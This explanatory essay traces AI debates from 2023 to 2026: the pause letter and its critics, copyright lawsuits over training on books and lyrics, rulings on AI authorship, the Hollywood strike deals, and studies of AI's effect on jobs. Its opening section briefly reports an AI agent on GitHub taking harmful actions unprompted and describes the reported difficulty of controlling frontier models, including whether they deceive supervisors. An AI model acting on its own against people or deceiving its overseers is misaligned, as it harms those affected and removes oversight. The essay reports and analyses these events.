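### What became of the claims made in 2023

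The institute was right about where capabilities were heading. In March 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that AI was "human-competitive", and Kapoor and Narayanan were right that passing an exam designed for people proves little about usefulness at work. That doubt is no longer tenable in mathematics, where an unreleased version of Claude has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unsolved for more than 150 years. The reply's dismissal of "imagined" powerful minds is therefore outdated, at least regarding their power.

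The letter's claim that even the creators of these systems could not reliably control them has also held up. Its implied timing was wrong, since the pause never came and the models that followed GPT-4 did not cause a catastrophe. A supporter could answer that the pause was meant to allow time for safety research, and that the employees who spoke to Mills show how much the companies still need it. Takeover and extinction remain unconfirmed forecasts, but their absence over the past three years is weak evidence against a danger that was always expected to come from later systems.

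Later events have supported several claims from the other side. In 2023 the reply blamed the race on the profit motive, and in 2026 employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profits over safety. Kapoor and Narayanan predicted that talk of extreme danger would lead companies to restrict access to their models. People at OpenAI and Anthropic are now debating whether to keep their strongest models for internal use, though the reported difficulty of controlling those models is a better reason than the hype Kapoor and Narayanan had in mind. Kapoor and Narayanan also thought it hopeless to contain know-how that was already widespread, and Christiano's fear of theft rests on a similar observation.

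The view that warnings of catastrophe are just advertising has become harder to defend. It was somewhat plausible when chief executives signed a one-sentence statement that committed them to nothing, but it doesn't explain why employees would anonymously tell a reporter that their company's next product may be unfit to sell.

It is also no longer easy to sort harms into present and future ones. Kapoor and Narayanan had listed AI assistants that take harmful actions as a near-term security risk, in contrast to the institute's fears about losing control. The agent on GitHub took harmful actions without any hacker telling it to, so the episode fits both categories.

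### Different reasons for the same restrictions

Struckman and Kupiec wrote to 143 early signatories of the pause letter in 2023, and 37 contributed. Almost none had much hope of a pause when they signed, and a large majority did not expect an apocalypse. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". The participants wanted developers, regulators or the public to pay attention, and their own worries included misinformation, lost jobs and people's attachment to chatbots. The sample is small and leans towards MIT, but it shows that signing the letter did not necessarily mean agreeing with its theory of AI.

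People can support the same rule without agreeing on why it is needed. If a law required independent experts to test a model before its release, someone who thinks AI is unreliable would expect the testers to find false answers and bias, while someone who thinks it is dangerously capable would expect them to find that it can break into computers or deceive its supervisors. Both would believe that the law prevents harm. The same applies to watermarks, which both the letter and the reply supported, and to making companies liable for damage. Later in 2023, Gebru and researchers from Google DeepMind signed the same statement against AI harms, VentureBeat reported. Alondra Nelson, a former White House adviser who shared the statement, cited a policy group's view that both present harms and uncertain future ones "warrant urgent attention".

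The institute has since taken up some of its critics' language. Its *Pro-Human AI Declaration* of March 2026 objects to replacing people at work and to "concentrating power in unaccountable institutions", which is close to what the Stochastic Parrots reply had said three years earlier.

The two camps stop agreeing when a rule's value depends on the facts they dispute. Narayanan and Kapoor regard superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, as an incoherent idea, so a ban on it would seem to them to prohibit nothing definite. They would rather make society resilient enough to absorb accidents and misuse, whoever causes them. A reviewer in the law journal Jotwell points out that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI is causing now, such as deepfakes. The camps disagree most sharply about secrecy. Keeping the strongest models inside the companies might appeal to someone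 who mainly fears misuse by outsiders, although Anthropic itself told Mills that this "doesn't make it safe". Critics who complained in 2023 that a few companies held too much power would see it as making that problem worse.

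## 2023 to 2026: complaints about authorship, consent and credit

By March 2023, when critics of the pause letter complained that AI companies were taking data on a massive scale, illustrators had been saying so for months and three of them had sued. The illustrators' campaign took off in the weeks after ChatGPT's release, before the complaint about false answers had faded.

People often treat three complaints as one. The first, about consent, is that developers trained models on people's work without asking or paying them. The second, about imitation, is that a model can produce pictures or prose in the style of a living artist. The third, about credit, is that people present a machine's output as if a person had made it. Making models more accurate doesn't address any of these complaints. A developer who paid for every picture in its training data would address the complaint about consent,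 but its model could still imitate an illustrator, and a user could still claim the result as their own work.

### From ArtStation to the New York Times

In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained on billions of captioned pictures from the web. Users soon found that adding an artist's name to a prompt produced images close to that artist's style. They used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish painter of fantasy scenes, in tens of thousands of prompts. Rutkowski had not agreed to any of this, and he feared that the imitations would make his own work hard to find online.

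In December, artists flooded the front page of ArtStation, a portfolio site for professionals, with copies of a sign reading "No to AI generated images". They objected that the site displayed AI pictures beside their work and that developers could collect it for training. ArtStation did not ban AI pictures, but it gave artists a tag to mark their work as off limits to developers.

The illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz sued Stability AI and two other companies in California in January 2023. Their lawyers called Stable Diffusion a "21st-century collage tool", which is misleading. The model can't contain copies of all the pictures it learned from, because it takes up about four gigabytes and there were more than two billion of them. That leaves about two bytes for each picture, enough to store two letters. It does contain some copies, since Nicholas Carlini and colleagues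 extracted about a hundred near-copies of training pictures that same month, mostly ones that appeared many times in the data. The judge dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023 but let rewritten copyright claims go ahead in August 2024.

Imitating a style is harder to sue over than copying a work, because copyright protects particular pictures and passages but not general styles. A painter who has learned to work like Rutkowski may sell the results. The same rule has so far applied to AI output, unless it comes too close to a particular work.

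Writers organised in the summer of 2023, while Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike partly over AI. In July the Authors Guild, a professional body for American writers, sent six technology companies an open letter signed by more than 10,000 people. The signatories asked the companies to get permission to use their books, and to pay for past and current use. They also wanted payment when a model's output drew on their work, even if the output was legal, which goes beyond copyright law. In September the Guild and 17 authors, including John Grisham and George R. R. Martin, sued OpenAI.

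The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft that December. The newspaper attached a hundred examples in which GPT-4 had repeated long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called such repetition a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating the model to produce it. In the same lawsuit, the Times also complained that Microsoft's chatbot had credited it with claims it never published.

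### The four factors of fair use

These suits largely depend on fair use, the rule in US copyright law that allows some copying without permission. A judge weighs four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, the amount copied, and the effect on the market for the original. Judge Vince Chhabria of the US District Court for the Northern District of California set them out in *Order Denying the Plaintiffs’ Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), in a suit thirteen authors brought against Meta.

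The purpose of the copying favours developers, because a judge is more likely to excuse copying that is "transformative", meaning that it does something new instead of standing in for the original. A developer copies a novel to extract patterns from it, and nobody reads the copy as a novel. But the developer usually hopes to make money, which weakens its case. The nature of the work favours authors, since a novel gets more protection than a list of facts. The amount copied also seems to favour authors, since developers copy whole books, but courts have sometimes accepted complete copying when the purpose required it and the public never saw the copies.

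According to Chhabria, the effect on the market is the most important factor because copyright exists to preserve people's incentive to create. Authors have described several ways in which training might hurt them. A chatbot could reproduce enough of a book to replace it. Authors could lose licence fees when developers copy their books without paying. A model could also produce so many similar books that readers buy fewer of the existing ones, which lawyers call market dilution.

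The objection about licences has done badly in California, though it seems the natural legal form of the complaint about consent. Chhabria called it a clear loser. William Alsup, another judge of the same court, held that the market for training licences "is not one the Copyright Act entitles Authors to exploit", according to a summary by the law firm Kilpatrick. The objection is circular because every copier could have bought a licence. If a missing fee counted as harm, there would be harm in every case, and the factor would not help decide any of them. But in a Delaware case in February 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas did count the effect on a potential market for AI training data.

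### Two rulings in June 2025

Alsup ruled first, on 23 June 2025, in a suit that three authors had brought against Anthropic. His *Order on Fair Use* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how the company got its books. Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to avoid what its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the "legal/practice/business slog". It later bought millions of print books, often second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

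Alsup held that training on the books was fair use. Scanning the purchased books was also fair use, because Anthropic had only replaced paper copies with digital ones and had not shared them. He did not excuse the pirated library, which Anthropic kept even after deciding never to train on some of the books. In a passage quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025), he went further and called piracy of books that are on sale "inherently, irredeemably infringing", even if the company immediately trains on the copies and then discards them. He added that he didn't need that rule to decide the case.

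The three authors did not allege that Claude had ever given users a copy of their books, but they feared competition from the books it could help other people write. Alsup compared this to "training schoolchildren to write well", which might also produce an explosion of competing works, and said copyright law was not concerned with that kind of competition.

Two days later Chhabria rejected the comparison, because a child who learns to write does not become a product that lets one person produce countless books in a fraction of the usual time. He thought Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but lesser-known biographies of Johnson would lose some. Ordinary romances and spy novels were also at risk, but memoirs were perhaps less so, because readers care who wrote them. He concluded that training on copyrighted books without permission would probably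 be illegal in most cases.

Meta still won the case. The thirteen authors had argued mainly that its Llama models could reproduce snippets of their books and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees, and they offered no evidence of dilution. Chhabria stressed that the ruling affected only those authors and did not make Meta's conduct lawful. His argument about dilution was the most encouraging thing a judge had written for authors, but it did not decide the case, so other judges are free to ignore it.

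Chhabria has the better argument about scale. Copyright law has always tolerated competition from new writers, partly because their number is limited and they work slowly. But dilution is hard to prove. The new romances need not contain a sentence by the writer whose readers they take, and they might appear even if the developer had left that writer's books out of the training data. A writer would need to show that training on protected books made the competition worse than it would have been from a model trained on out-of-copyright or licensed ones. If courts accept the theory, US copyright law will have come closer than before to recognising the complaint about imitation. DeepMind's 2021 report had already warned of such lost sales.

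### What Anthropic paid for

Alsup sent the dispute over the pirated library to trial, and Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that another judge, Araceli Martínez-Olguín, gave final approval in July 2026. Authors and publishers receive about $3,000 for each of more than 482,000 books, and they had claimed about 91 per cent of the books. Some objected that the payments were too small or the lawyers' fees too high, but the judge rejected those objections, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval* (2026).

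The settlement covered 482,000 books, far fewer than seven million, because many of the pirated copies were duplicates and books had to meet certain conditions, such as prompt registration with the US Copyright Office. Anthropic still had good reason to avoid a trial, since the law allows damages of up to $150,000 per work for deliberate infringement, or about $72 billion in total. The lowest ordinary award is $750 per work, a quarter of what Anthropic agreed to pay per book.

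The settlement resolves a claim about piracy, though news stories often describe the money as payment for training. Alsup had already ruled that the training was legal. Under his reasoning, if Anthropic had bought one second-hand copy of each book, scanned it and trained on the scan, it would have owed the authors nothing, and they would have earned nothing from the second-hand sales either. The settlement also gave Anthropic no licence for future training. It did not give writers a say in whether a model learns from their books, which some had wanted.

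### ROSS, and a ruling from Munich

On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first federal appeals court to rule on AI training, and it ruled against the developer, ROSS Intelligence, a defunct start-up that had built a search engine for legal questions. Its rival Westlaw, owned by Thomson Reuters, prints short summaries called headnotes above each court decision. Contractors for ROSS used thousands of these headnotes to write about 25,000 memos, each pairing a legal question with passages from court decisions, and ROSS trained its system on the memos. Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, held for a unanimous panel that this was not fair use. ROSS had set out to replace Westlaw, ran advertisements comparing the two, and won over some law firms.

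ROSS had argued that it used the headnotes only in training and never showed them to customers. The judges treated training as an intermediate step towards a competing product. They called the use "minimally transformative at best", according to TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial* (2026).

The ruling does not settle the question for generative AI because, as Montgomery-Reeves pointed out, ROSS's system generated nothing and only returned existing passages from public court decisions. Headnotes are also less creative than novels, and ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with any single book, as Jahner (2026) noted before the hearing in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*. The decision binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, whereas the best-known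 suits against chatbot makers are in New York and California.

Lawyers nevertheless expect other parties to test the reasoning almost immediately, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*. Madigan (2026), in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, argued for copyright owners on the website of a group that represents them. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) calls the ruling a disservice to fair use. Developers have some reason to worry. If judges focus on the finished product rather than the training, it matters less that nobody outside the company sees the copies. But a developer can reply that people use chatbots for emails, code and much else, so a chatbot is a poor substitute for a particular novel, whereas ROSS was a closer substitute for Westlaw. Williams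 (2026), in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, reported that the question was still open in the United States as of 5 November 2026.

In November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany. The case concerned the lyrics of nine well-known German songs, which ChatGPT repeated in answer to simple requests. Germany has no general rule of fair use, but European Union law lets developers copy works they can lawfully access in order to analyse them, unless the owner has opted out. The judges accepted that this exception could cover the copying needed to prepare training data. However, they held that the model had memorised the lyrics, and that storing them in its parameters was copying that required permission. The ruling was open to appeal.

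Alsup had also assumed, for the sake of argument, that Anthropic's models kept compressed copies of the books. This did not change his conclusion, because filters screened the models' output and the authors did not claim that any copies had reached users. The Munich court held that the copy inside the model was itself an infringement.

### Whether learning is copying

Technology companies argue that their systems study existing works to learn how to create new ones (Claims Journal, *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright ‘Fair Use’ Ruling Against One-Time Competitor*, 2025). Alsup accepted a version of this argument, writing that Anthropic's models had trained on books "like any reader aspiring to be a writer" (quoted in IPWatchdog, *Judge Calls Anthropic’s Training of LLMs with Authors’ Works ‘Quintessentially Transformative’*, 2025). The argument has force. Writers don't pay a novelist for what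 they learn from her book about building suspense. If learning required a licence, authors would gain control over techniques and ideas that copyright has always left free.

Critics answer that training involves literal copying. Alsup's order describes how Anthropic's engineers copied each chosen book from the library into a training set, made a cleaned version, and converted that into a sequence of numbers, which they copied repeatedly during training. Anthropic admitted that it could not practically estimate the total number of copies. A person who reads a book makes no such copies. Defenders can reply that these copies are a by-product that nobody reads, like the copy a web browser makes to display a page. That reply is reasonable, but it fails when a model can recite the book afterwards.

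Chhabria's point about scale is a better answer, because it holds even if the model never reproduces its training text. A writer who publishes a novel accepts that some readers will become rivals, but not necessarily that a machine will learn from every novel at once and then write for anyone who asks. The comparison with human learning therefore answers the complaint about imitation fairly well, since human artists imitate each other too, but it is a much weaker answer to the complaint about consent.

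Developers also say that asking everyone for permission would be impractical, and the court records partly support them. Meta tried to license books and discussed spending up to $100 million, but Chhabria noted in his order that individual authors usually held the rights and that no organisation could license them collectively. Anthropic made less effort. Its new head of book acquisition sent "an email or two" to major publishers in 2024 and let the conversations lapse. Alsup found that Anthropic could have trained its models without such books, though it would have had to hire writers to produce good examples and use more energy. Anthropic wanted the books for the quality of their writing, so it is hard to claim that their authors contributed nothing worth paying for.

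Chhabria called it ridiculous to suggest that having to pay authors would stop the technology. Meta expected generative AI to bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion over ten years, and he thought companies with such prospects would find a way to compensate authors. He also pointed out that a developer who loses on fair use can often continue by paying for a licence.

### Who counts as the author

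The complaint about credit reached the newspapers in 2022, when Jason Allen won first prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made using the image generator Midjourney. He had written "via Midjourney" on his entry, but the judges did not know what Midjourney was. They later said they would have given him the prize even if they had known. Other artists were angry and accused Allen of taking credit for work that a machine had done.

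Allen then tried to register the picture with the US Copyright Office. He said he had revised his instructions at least 624 times and edited the result in Photoshop. The Office refused in 2023 because he would not give up his claim to the parts that Midjourney had generated.

The Office explained its general position in a January 2025 report. Copyright covers only what a person has expressed, so someone who uses AI as a tool can own their own contribution, such as a drawing that remains visible in the output, an original arrangement of generated pictures, or substantial changes to one of them. Instructions to a generator are not enough by themselves, at least with current tools, because they convey what the user wants without controlling how the software carries it out. The report gives the example of a request for a picture of a cat in glasses and a dressing gown, reading the Sunday newspaper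 and smoking a pipe. The generator determined the breed, pose and expression, and added a human hand holding the newspaper, which the user had not asked for.

This distinction is sensible but not sharp. Photographers own their photographs without choosing every leaf on a tree, though they can usually predict and control much more of the result than people using generators can. If generators become easier to direct, the Office's reason for refusing protection will weaken, and the report allows for that.

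In March 2025, a US federal appeals court ruled in Thaler v. Perlmutter that a work must have a human author to be registered for copyright. Stephen Thaler, a computer scientist, had applied to register a picture called "A Recent Entrance to Paradise" and named his software as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and the court upheld its decision. Thaler also argued that he was the author because he had built and run the software, but he raised this too late for the court to consider it. The judges said expressly that people can have copyright in works they make with the help of AI, but they did not decide how much help is too much. Many people nevertheless believe that American courts have ruled out copyright for all works made with AI. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Some headlines presented this as a ruling on AI art, but the court takes no position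 on who was right when it declines a case.

Copyright doesn't settle the complaint about credit. It determines who may stop others from copying a work, and someone who puts their name on a novel that a chatbot wrote can sell it without owning any copyright in it. An applicant for copyright registration must tell the Copyright Office about substantial AI material, but no general rule of US copyright law requires a seller to tell readers. Since January 2025, the Authors Guild has tried to fill that gap by letting authors put a "Human Authored" mark on books they wrote themselves. Mathematicians have since begun arguing about who should sign a proof that an AI system found.

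### What online creative communities discussed

Lawsuits show what the most committed objectors want, but they are poor evidence of how much other artists and writers care. For *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) collected 122,506 conversations about AI from 80 creative communities on Reddit, from April 2022 to February 2025. Most were about getting the tools to work. The researchers read 900 conversations closely and found that 810 were actually about AI. Of those, 93 concerned ethics. Only 8 of the 93 were mainly about copyright, a category that included a request for examples of artists who had lost credit, rights or payment, while 36 were about effects on jobs, creative work and education.

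Those figures probably understate the anger among artists. Many of the 80 communities exist for users of particular tools, such as Stable Diffusion, and people who refuse to use a generator have little reason to post there. One user asked how to answer the claim that AI "steals" artists' jobs. The researchers also chose equal numbers of conversations from six broad topics, so the shares in their sample don't represent those in the whole collection.

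In Liu and colleagues' data, conversations about ethics rose from 70 in October 2022 to 276 in December. ChatGPT came out in between, and the app Lensa became popular by selling users AI portraits of themselves, which led to arguments about originality and artistic credit. The ArtStation protest also took place in December. The counts can't separate the effects of these events, and the paper makes no strong claim about cause. But the counts show that ethical objections, including those about credit, were rising while Stack Overflow was banning ChatGPT for its wrong answers.

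Posts on X that mentioned both AI and libraries also surged during arguments about ethics or intellectual property, according to *Exploring Public Perceptions of Generative AI in Libraries* (Li, Mandaloju and Chen, 2025). The study covered 112,046 posts from November 2022 to November 2024, and their tone was mostly negative. However, 73 per cent were reposts, so a few popular complaints could account for much of the total.

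## 2023 to 2026: complaints about jobs and pay

Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike in May 2023 for 148 days. Actors joined them in July and were on strike for 118 days. The two unions had not been on strike together for more than 60 years. The writers' first complaint about AI was about credit, as the illustrators' had been. But credit affects a screenwriter's pay, so the dispute soon became about whether studios could use AI to hire writers on worse terms, or eventually do without them.

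### How credit became pay

Just before the strike, the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, set out both sides' positions (WGA, 2023). AI came last among the disputed items, most of which concerned pay and staffing. The union wanted the studios to agree to a ban on using AI to write or rewrite scripts, treating its output as source material, or training it on scripts covered by the contract. The studios rejected these terms and offered annual meetings about technology.

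The writers' main worry was lower pay. Revising a script pays much less than writing one, and *Hollywood Unions Take Different Approaches to AI Protections* (2023) reports that writers expected studios to generate first drafts with AI and then hire people only to revise them. The studios treated the matter as a question of credit. *Read the Alliance of Motion Picture and Television Producer Positions* (2023), from their negotiating body, AMPTP, pointed out that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person, so AI could not receive a writing credit. But a studio could still save money without crediting the software, as long as it didn't treat the human as the first writer.

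WGA's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that under the deal that ended the strike, a studio that gives a writer an AI-generated screenplay must treat them as the screenplay's first writer and can't just pay a rewrite fee. The studio must also disclose that the material came from AI, and it can't require writers to use a chatbot. The deal did not ban training AI on writers' work, although Axios' *Writers strike officially over, ending second-longest walkout in WGA history* (2023) reported that it did. The union only reserved its right to argue that such training was already prohibited.

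The rule on first drafts removes the saving from a machine-written draft, but it doesn't require a studio to hire anyone. To protect hiring, the writers won minimum staffing levels on many shows, which the studios had dismissed in May as a "hiring quota". Mike Schur, who sat on the union's bargaining committee, feared that by the next negotiations in 2026 the studios might say "we don't need you". Writers could stop production in 2023 because studios still needed them, and they might have lost that power by waiting. In *Writers strike*, Dalton (2023) thought widespread replacement very unlikely within a three-year contract, but noted that unions struggle to win back what they have conceded.

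Actors worried about scans of their faces and recordings of their voices. According to their union, SAG-AFTRA, its chief negotiator, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, claimed that the studios wanted to scan background actors for one day's pay and use the scans forever. The studios called a similar description a deliberate distortion and said that their offer required consent. SAG-AFTRA's *TV/Theatrical Contracts 2023 Referendum Booklet* (2023) sets out what the actors won. A studio needed an actor's consent to create a digital replica of them, and usually to use it in scenes they did not perform. If it used the replica in the film it had hired the actor for, it generally owed them for the days they would have worked, so, as with the writers' rule, it saved little on fees. The actors won less protection against "synthetic performers", which resemble no identifiable person. A studio had to notify the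 union and bargain over payment before using one in place of an actor, but the union could not veto it.

### The 2026 contracts

The writers' next negotiations took three weeks, without a strike. According to the WGA, the new four-year contract keeps the 2023 rules on AI and adds one about training. A studio that licenses scripts to train a commercial generative AI system must notify the union, which can ask to discuss payment for writers, but the contract doesn't set a payment. People familiar with the talks told TheWrap (*Writers Guild Releases Tentative Agreement With AMPTP*) that the studios didn't want to set one because none of them was about to sign such a licence. OpenAI had recently shut down its video generator, Sora, and its partnership with Disney had ended.

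The union's leaders said their biggest achievement was rescuing the health plan, which had lost $122 million of its reserves in two years. Medical costs had risen, and studios were making fewer programmes and employing fewer writers. TheWrap doesn't attribute this decline in work to AI, which the writers had already protected themselves against.

The actors negotiated more new rules on AI, partly because the AI-generated performer Tilly Norwood had caused controversy in 2025. Studios now state that they don't intend to put a synthetic performer in a human role unless it brings "significant additional value". They would have to show that value even in comparison with a digital replica of a real actor. The contract doesn't define the phrase, according to TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval*, so arbitrators may have to. However, the union can seek damages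 beyond the wages an actor would have earned, according to the Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). Without that provision, a studio could break the rule and owe only those wages.

The contract also bars studios from using an actor's replica during a strike if the use requires consent and the actor could have refused to work. Strikes are effective because they stop production, and a replica could have kept it going. This rule concerns only bargaining power, since it would matter even if studios paid the same for a replica as for an actor.

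### Freelancers after ChatGPT

Most people whose work a chatbot can do have no such contract. Freelancers who find work through websites are especially exposed, because a client can stop hiring them without dismissing anyone. They are also easy to study because the websites record each job.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou (2023) studied freelancers on the website Upwork before and after ChatGPT's release. They compared people in writing-related occupations with people whose work the chatbot affected less. They found that writers' monthly jobs fell by 2 per cent and their monthly earnings by 5.2 per cent, relative to the comparison group. A strong record on the site didn't protect freelancers from these losses. Freelancers who made images had suffered similar losses after the release of image generators.

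In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu counted job advertisements instead. They report that within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertisements for writing and coding jobs had fallen 21 per cent relative to those for jobs that depend more on manual skills. This is compatible with the 2 per cent fall in completed jobs per freelancer, because if some freelancers leave, those who stay can keep most of their work while the total shrinks.

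The subtraction removes the effect of a general slowdown only if the slowdown affects both groups equally. If rising interest rates led start-ups to cancel websites and marketing copy before anything else, the studies' estimates of ChatGPT's effect would include some of that loss. The speed and consistency of the results still make a real effect likely. But the results are weak evidence about salaried workers, who usually do many tasks besides the one a chatbot can take over.

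### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on employees comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, an August 2025 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University. It uses monthly records from ADP, the largest American payroll company, covering millions of workers. The paper sorts occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. Software development and customer service rank high, and home health care ranks low.

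Between late 2022 and July 2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 6 per cent. Employment of older workers in the same occupations rose by 6 to 9 per cent. The number of software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by nearly 20 per cent from its peak in late 2022. Pay changed much less than employment.

Many companies were cutting back in those years for reasons unrelated to AI. The Federal Reserve had raised interest rates from almost zero in March 2022 to more than 5 per cent by mid-2023, and technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. To account for this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared workers within the same company and month, so a company-wide hiring freeze would affect jobs exposed and unexposed to AI alike and would not distort the comparison. Young workers in the most exposed occupations still showed a 13 per cent relative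 decline in employment.

This is a good control, but it can't account for a shock that affects some occupations in a company more than others. A bank that hired too many junior programmers in 2021 might stop hiring them in 2023 while still recruiting branch staff. It would also tend to keep the programmers it already had, so young people would be affected most even if nobody at the bank used AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested for this by leaving out technology companies and computer occupations, and the pattern remained. They also found the losses mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, rather than to help them learn or check their work. Over-hiring doesn't readily explain that difference. The timing is weaker evidence that AI was the cause, because the decline began soon after ChatGPT's release, when few companies could have reorganised their work around it.

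The study therefore gives fairly strong evidence that something specific to exposed occupations was hurting young workers, and weaker evidence that AI accounted for all of the 13 per cent. It doesn't show that total employment fell, because older workers in the same occupations were gaining jobs.

### Why other studies find nothing

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) reached a different result in Denmark. They surveyed 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. People who used chatbots reported saving about 3 per cent of their time, but their earnings and hours changed almost exactly as non-users' did. The researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 1 per cent. The linked records make this better evidence than a survey alone. But the data end in 2024, and a study of people who already have jobs can easily miss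 graduates nobody hired.

A more recent American comparison, by the Stanford economic policy institute SIEPR, also found little sign that AI was raising unemployment. It divided workers into five groups by their exposure to AI and followed their unemployment rates into 2026. Since 2022, the rate had risen by 0.77 percentage points in the most exposed group and by 0.85 in the least exposed. If AI were putting large numbers of people out of work, unemployment should have risen more in the most exposed group.

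Both Stanford results can be true. Workers in their early twenties make up a small part of each group, so their losses can have little effect on the average. The government survey that SIEPR used also classifies unemployed people by their last job, so a graduate who has never had a job is in none of the five groups. This makes the comparison poor at detecting a shortage of first jobs, though it is good at detecting mass layoffs.

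Counts of layoffs share that weakness. Burleigh (2026), in *Apollo chief economist says there's 'zero evidence' AI is killing jobs*, cites an estimate that American employers linked 55,000 job cuts to AI in 2025, about 4.5 per cent of all layoffs that year. The figure may be too high, because it relies on the reasons companies give. OpenAI's Sam Altman is among those who accuse some employers of "AI washing", or blaming AI for cuts they would have made anyway. The figure may also be too low as a measure of lost jobs, because it leaves out jobs that disappear when people leave and are not replaced. The payments company Klarna, for example, stopped hiring in late 2023 and shrank from about 4,500 staff to 3,500 as people left.

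### The dispute of 2026

The most alarming forecasts have come from people who build or finance AI. Anthropic's Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10 to 20 per cent within five years. Early in 2026, the payments firm Block said it would cut about 4,000 jobs, nearly half its workforce, and attributed the cuts to efficiency gains from AI.

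Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, became the most quoted sceptic. In February, Fortune (2026) reported his view that AI had not yet shown up in data on employment, productivity or inflation. In late May he went further, saying there was "zero evidence" of job losses caused by AI. He cited the Jevons paradox, named after a Victorian economist who observed that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Making work cheaper can likewise increase the need for workers, but only if demand for the work grows enough. If AI halves the time needed to write a report, the same number of people keep their jobs only if clients want twice as many reports.

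Slok relied partly on employment figures from ADP, whose records Brynjolfsson and colleagues had also used. His claim was about total employment, while theirs was about one age group in certain occupations. A rising total can't show that nobody lost work to AI, because it includes jobs unrelated to AI and jobs created by the AI boom, such as building data centres. His phrase "zero evidence" was therefore too strong, though he was right that there had been no general collapse.

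In July Slok revised his position. He and Sania Edlich measured exposure by what people did with Claude rather than what AI could do in theory. They found that wages in the exposed occupations were growing more slowly, while employment was unchanged. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nearly a third of workers admit to sabotaging their company's AI*, quotes Slok's conclusion that companies were taking the gains from AI "through wage compression rather than workforce reduction".

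This is almost the reverse of the payroll study, which found falling employment among the young and little change in pay. The loss of junior workers can't easily explain Slok's result, because an occupation's average wage tends to rise when fewer of its workers are beginners. His finding deserves attention, but the slower growth might partly be a return to normal after pay for programmers and other office workers rose sharply during the pandemic hiring boom. Claude's users are also not a representative sample of workers.

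Other economists moved towards the view that AI had caused no general loss of jobs. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, saw no "significant impact" on the American labour market, according to Lichtenberg's *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong* (2026). In August, Brynjolfsson agreed that there was "still no sign of economy-wide job destruction", though he still expected AI to affect entry-level jobs, according to Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026). In September, Semafor's *AI is not yet driving US job losses* (2026) cited an estimate by The Economist that AI had created a million American jobs. Even if that estimate is right, a junior programmer may not be able to take a job installing equipment in a data centre. Amodei and Altman have also softened their warnings.

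One reason forecasts and results differ is that most jobs combine many tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Hinton's 2016 statement that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better than they could. Regulators have since cleared more than 500 AI imaging products, yet there is a shortage of radiologists. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with patients' histories, judge urgency and take responsibility for reports, and an ageing population needs more scans. This is less reassuring for a freelance copywriter, who may sell only the task that a chatbot performs, and for trainees, since employers often give beginners the simple, separable tasks.

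By late 2026, the evidence suggested that AI had not caused mass unemployment but had caused losses for some freelancers. Harm to young employees was plausible but harder to attribute to AI. None of these studies can rule out larger losses later, because they cover only what employers did with the models and working habits of the time.

### Graduates, office workers and journalists

At graduation ceremonies in May 2026, students booed speakers who praised AI. They were entering the labour market at about the same age as the workers for whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues had found the losses. According to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults*, unemployment among American college graduates under 29 averaged 3.1 per cent before the pandemic and 3.7 per cent since 2022. Remote work may explain part of this modest rise, since some employers are less willing to train beginners from a distance.

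Young people fear much larger job losses than those figures show. In a poll that Axios conducted with Generation Lab, 27 per cent of Americans aged 18 to 34 believed that they or someone they knew had lost a job because of AI, and most Americans under 30 expect it to reduce the number of jobs. The poll doesn't measure how many jobs AI has taken, because one dismissed worker may have dozens of friends and few of them know why the employer made the cut. But whatever the unemployment rate, graduates who boo a speaker may reasonably object to hearing praise for a technology whose makers have advertised it as a replacement for them.

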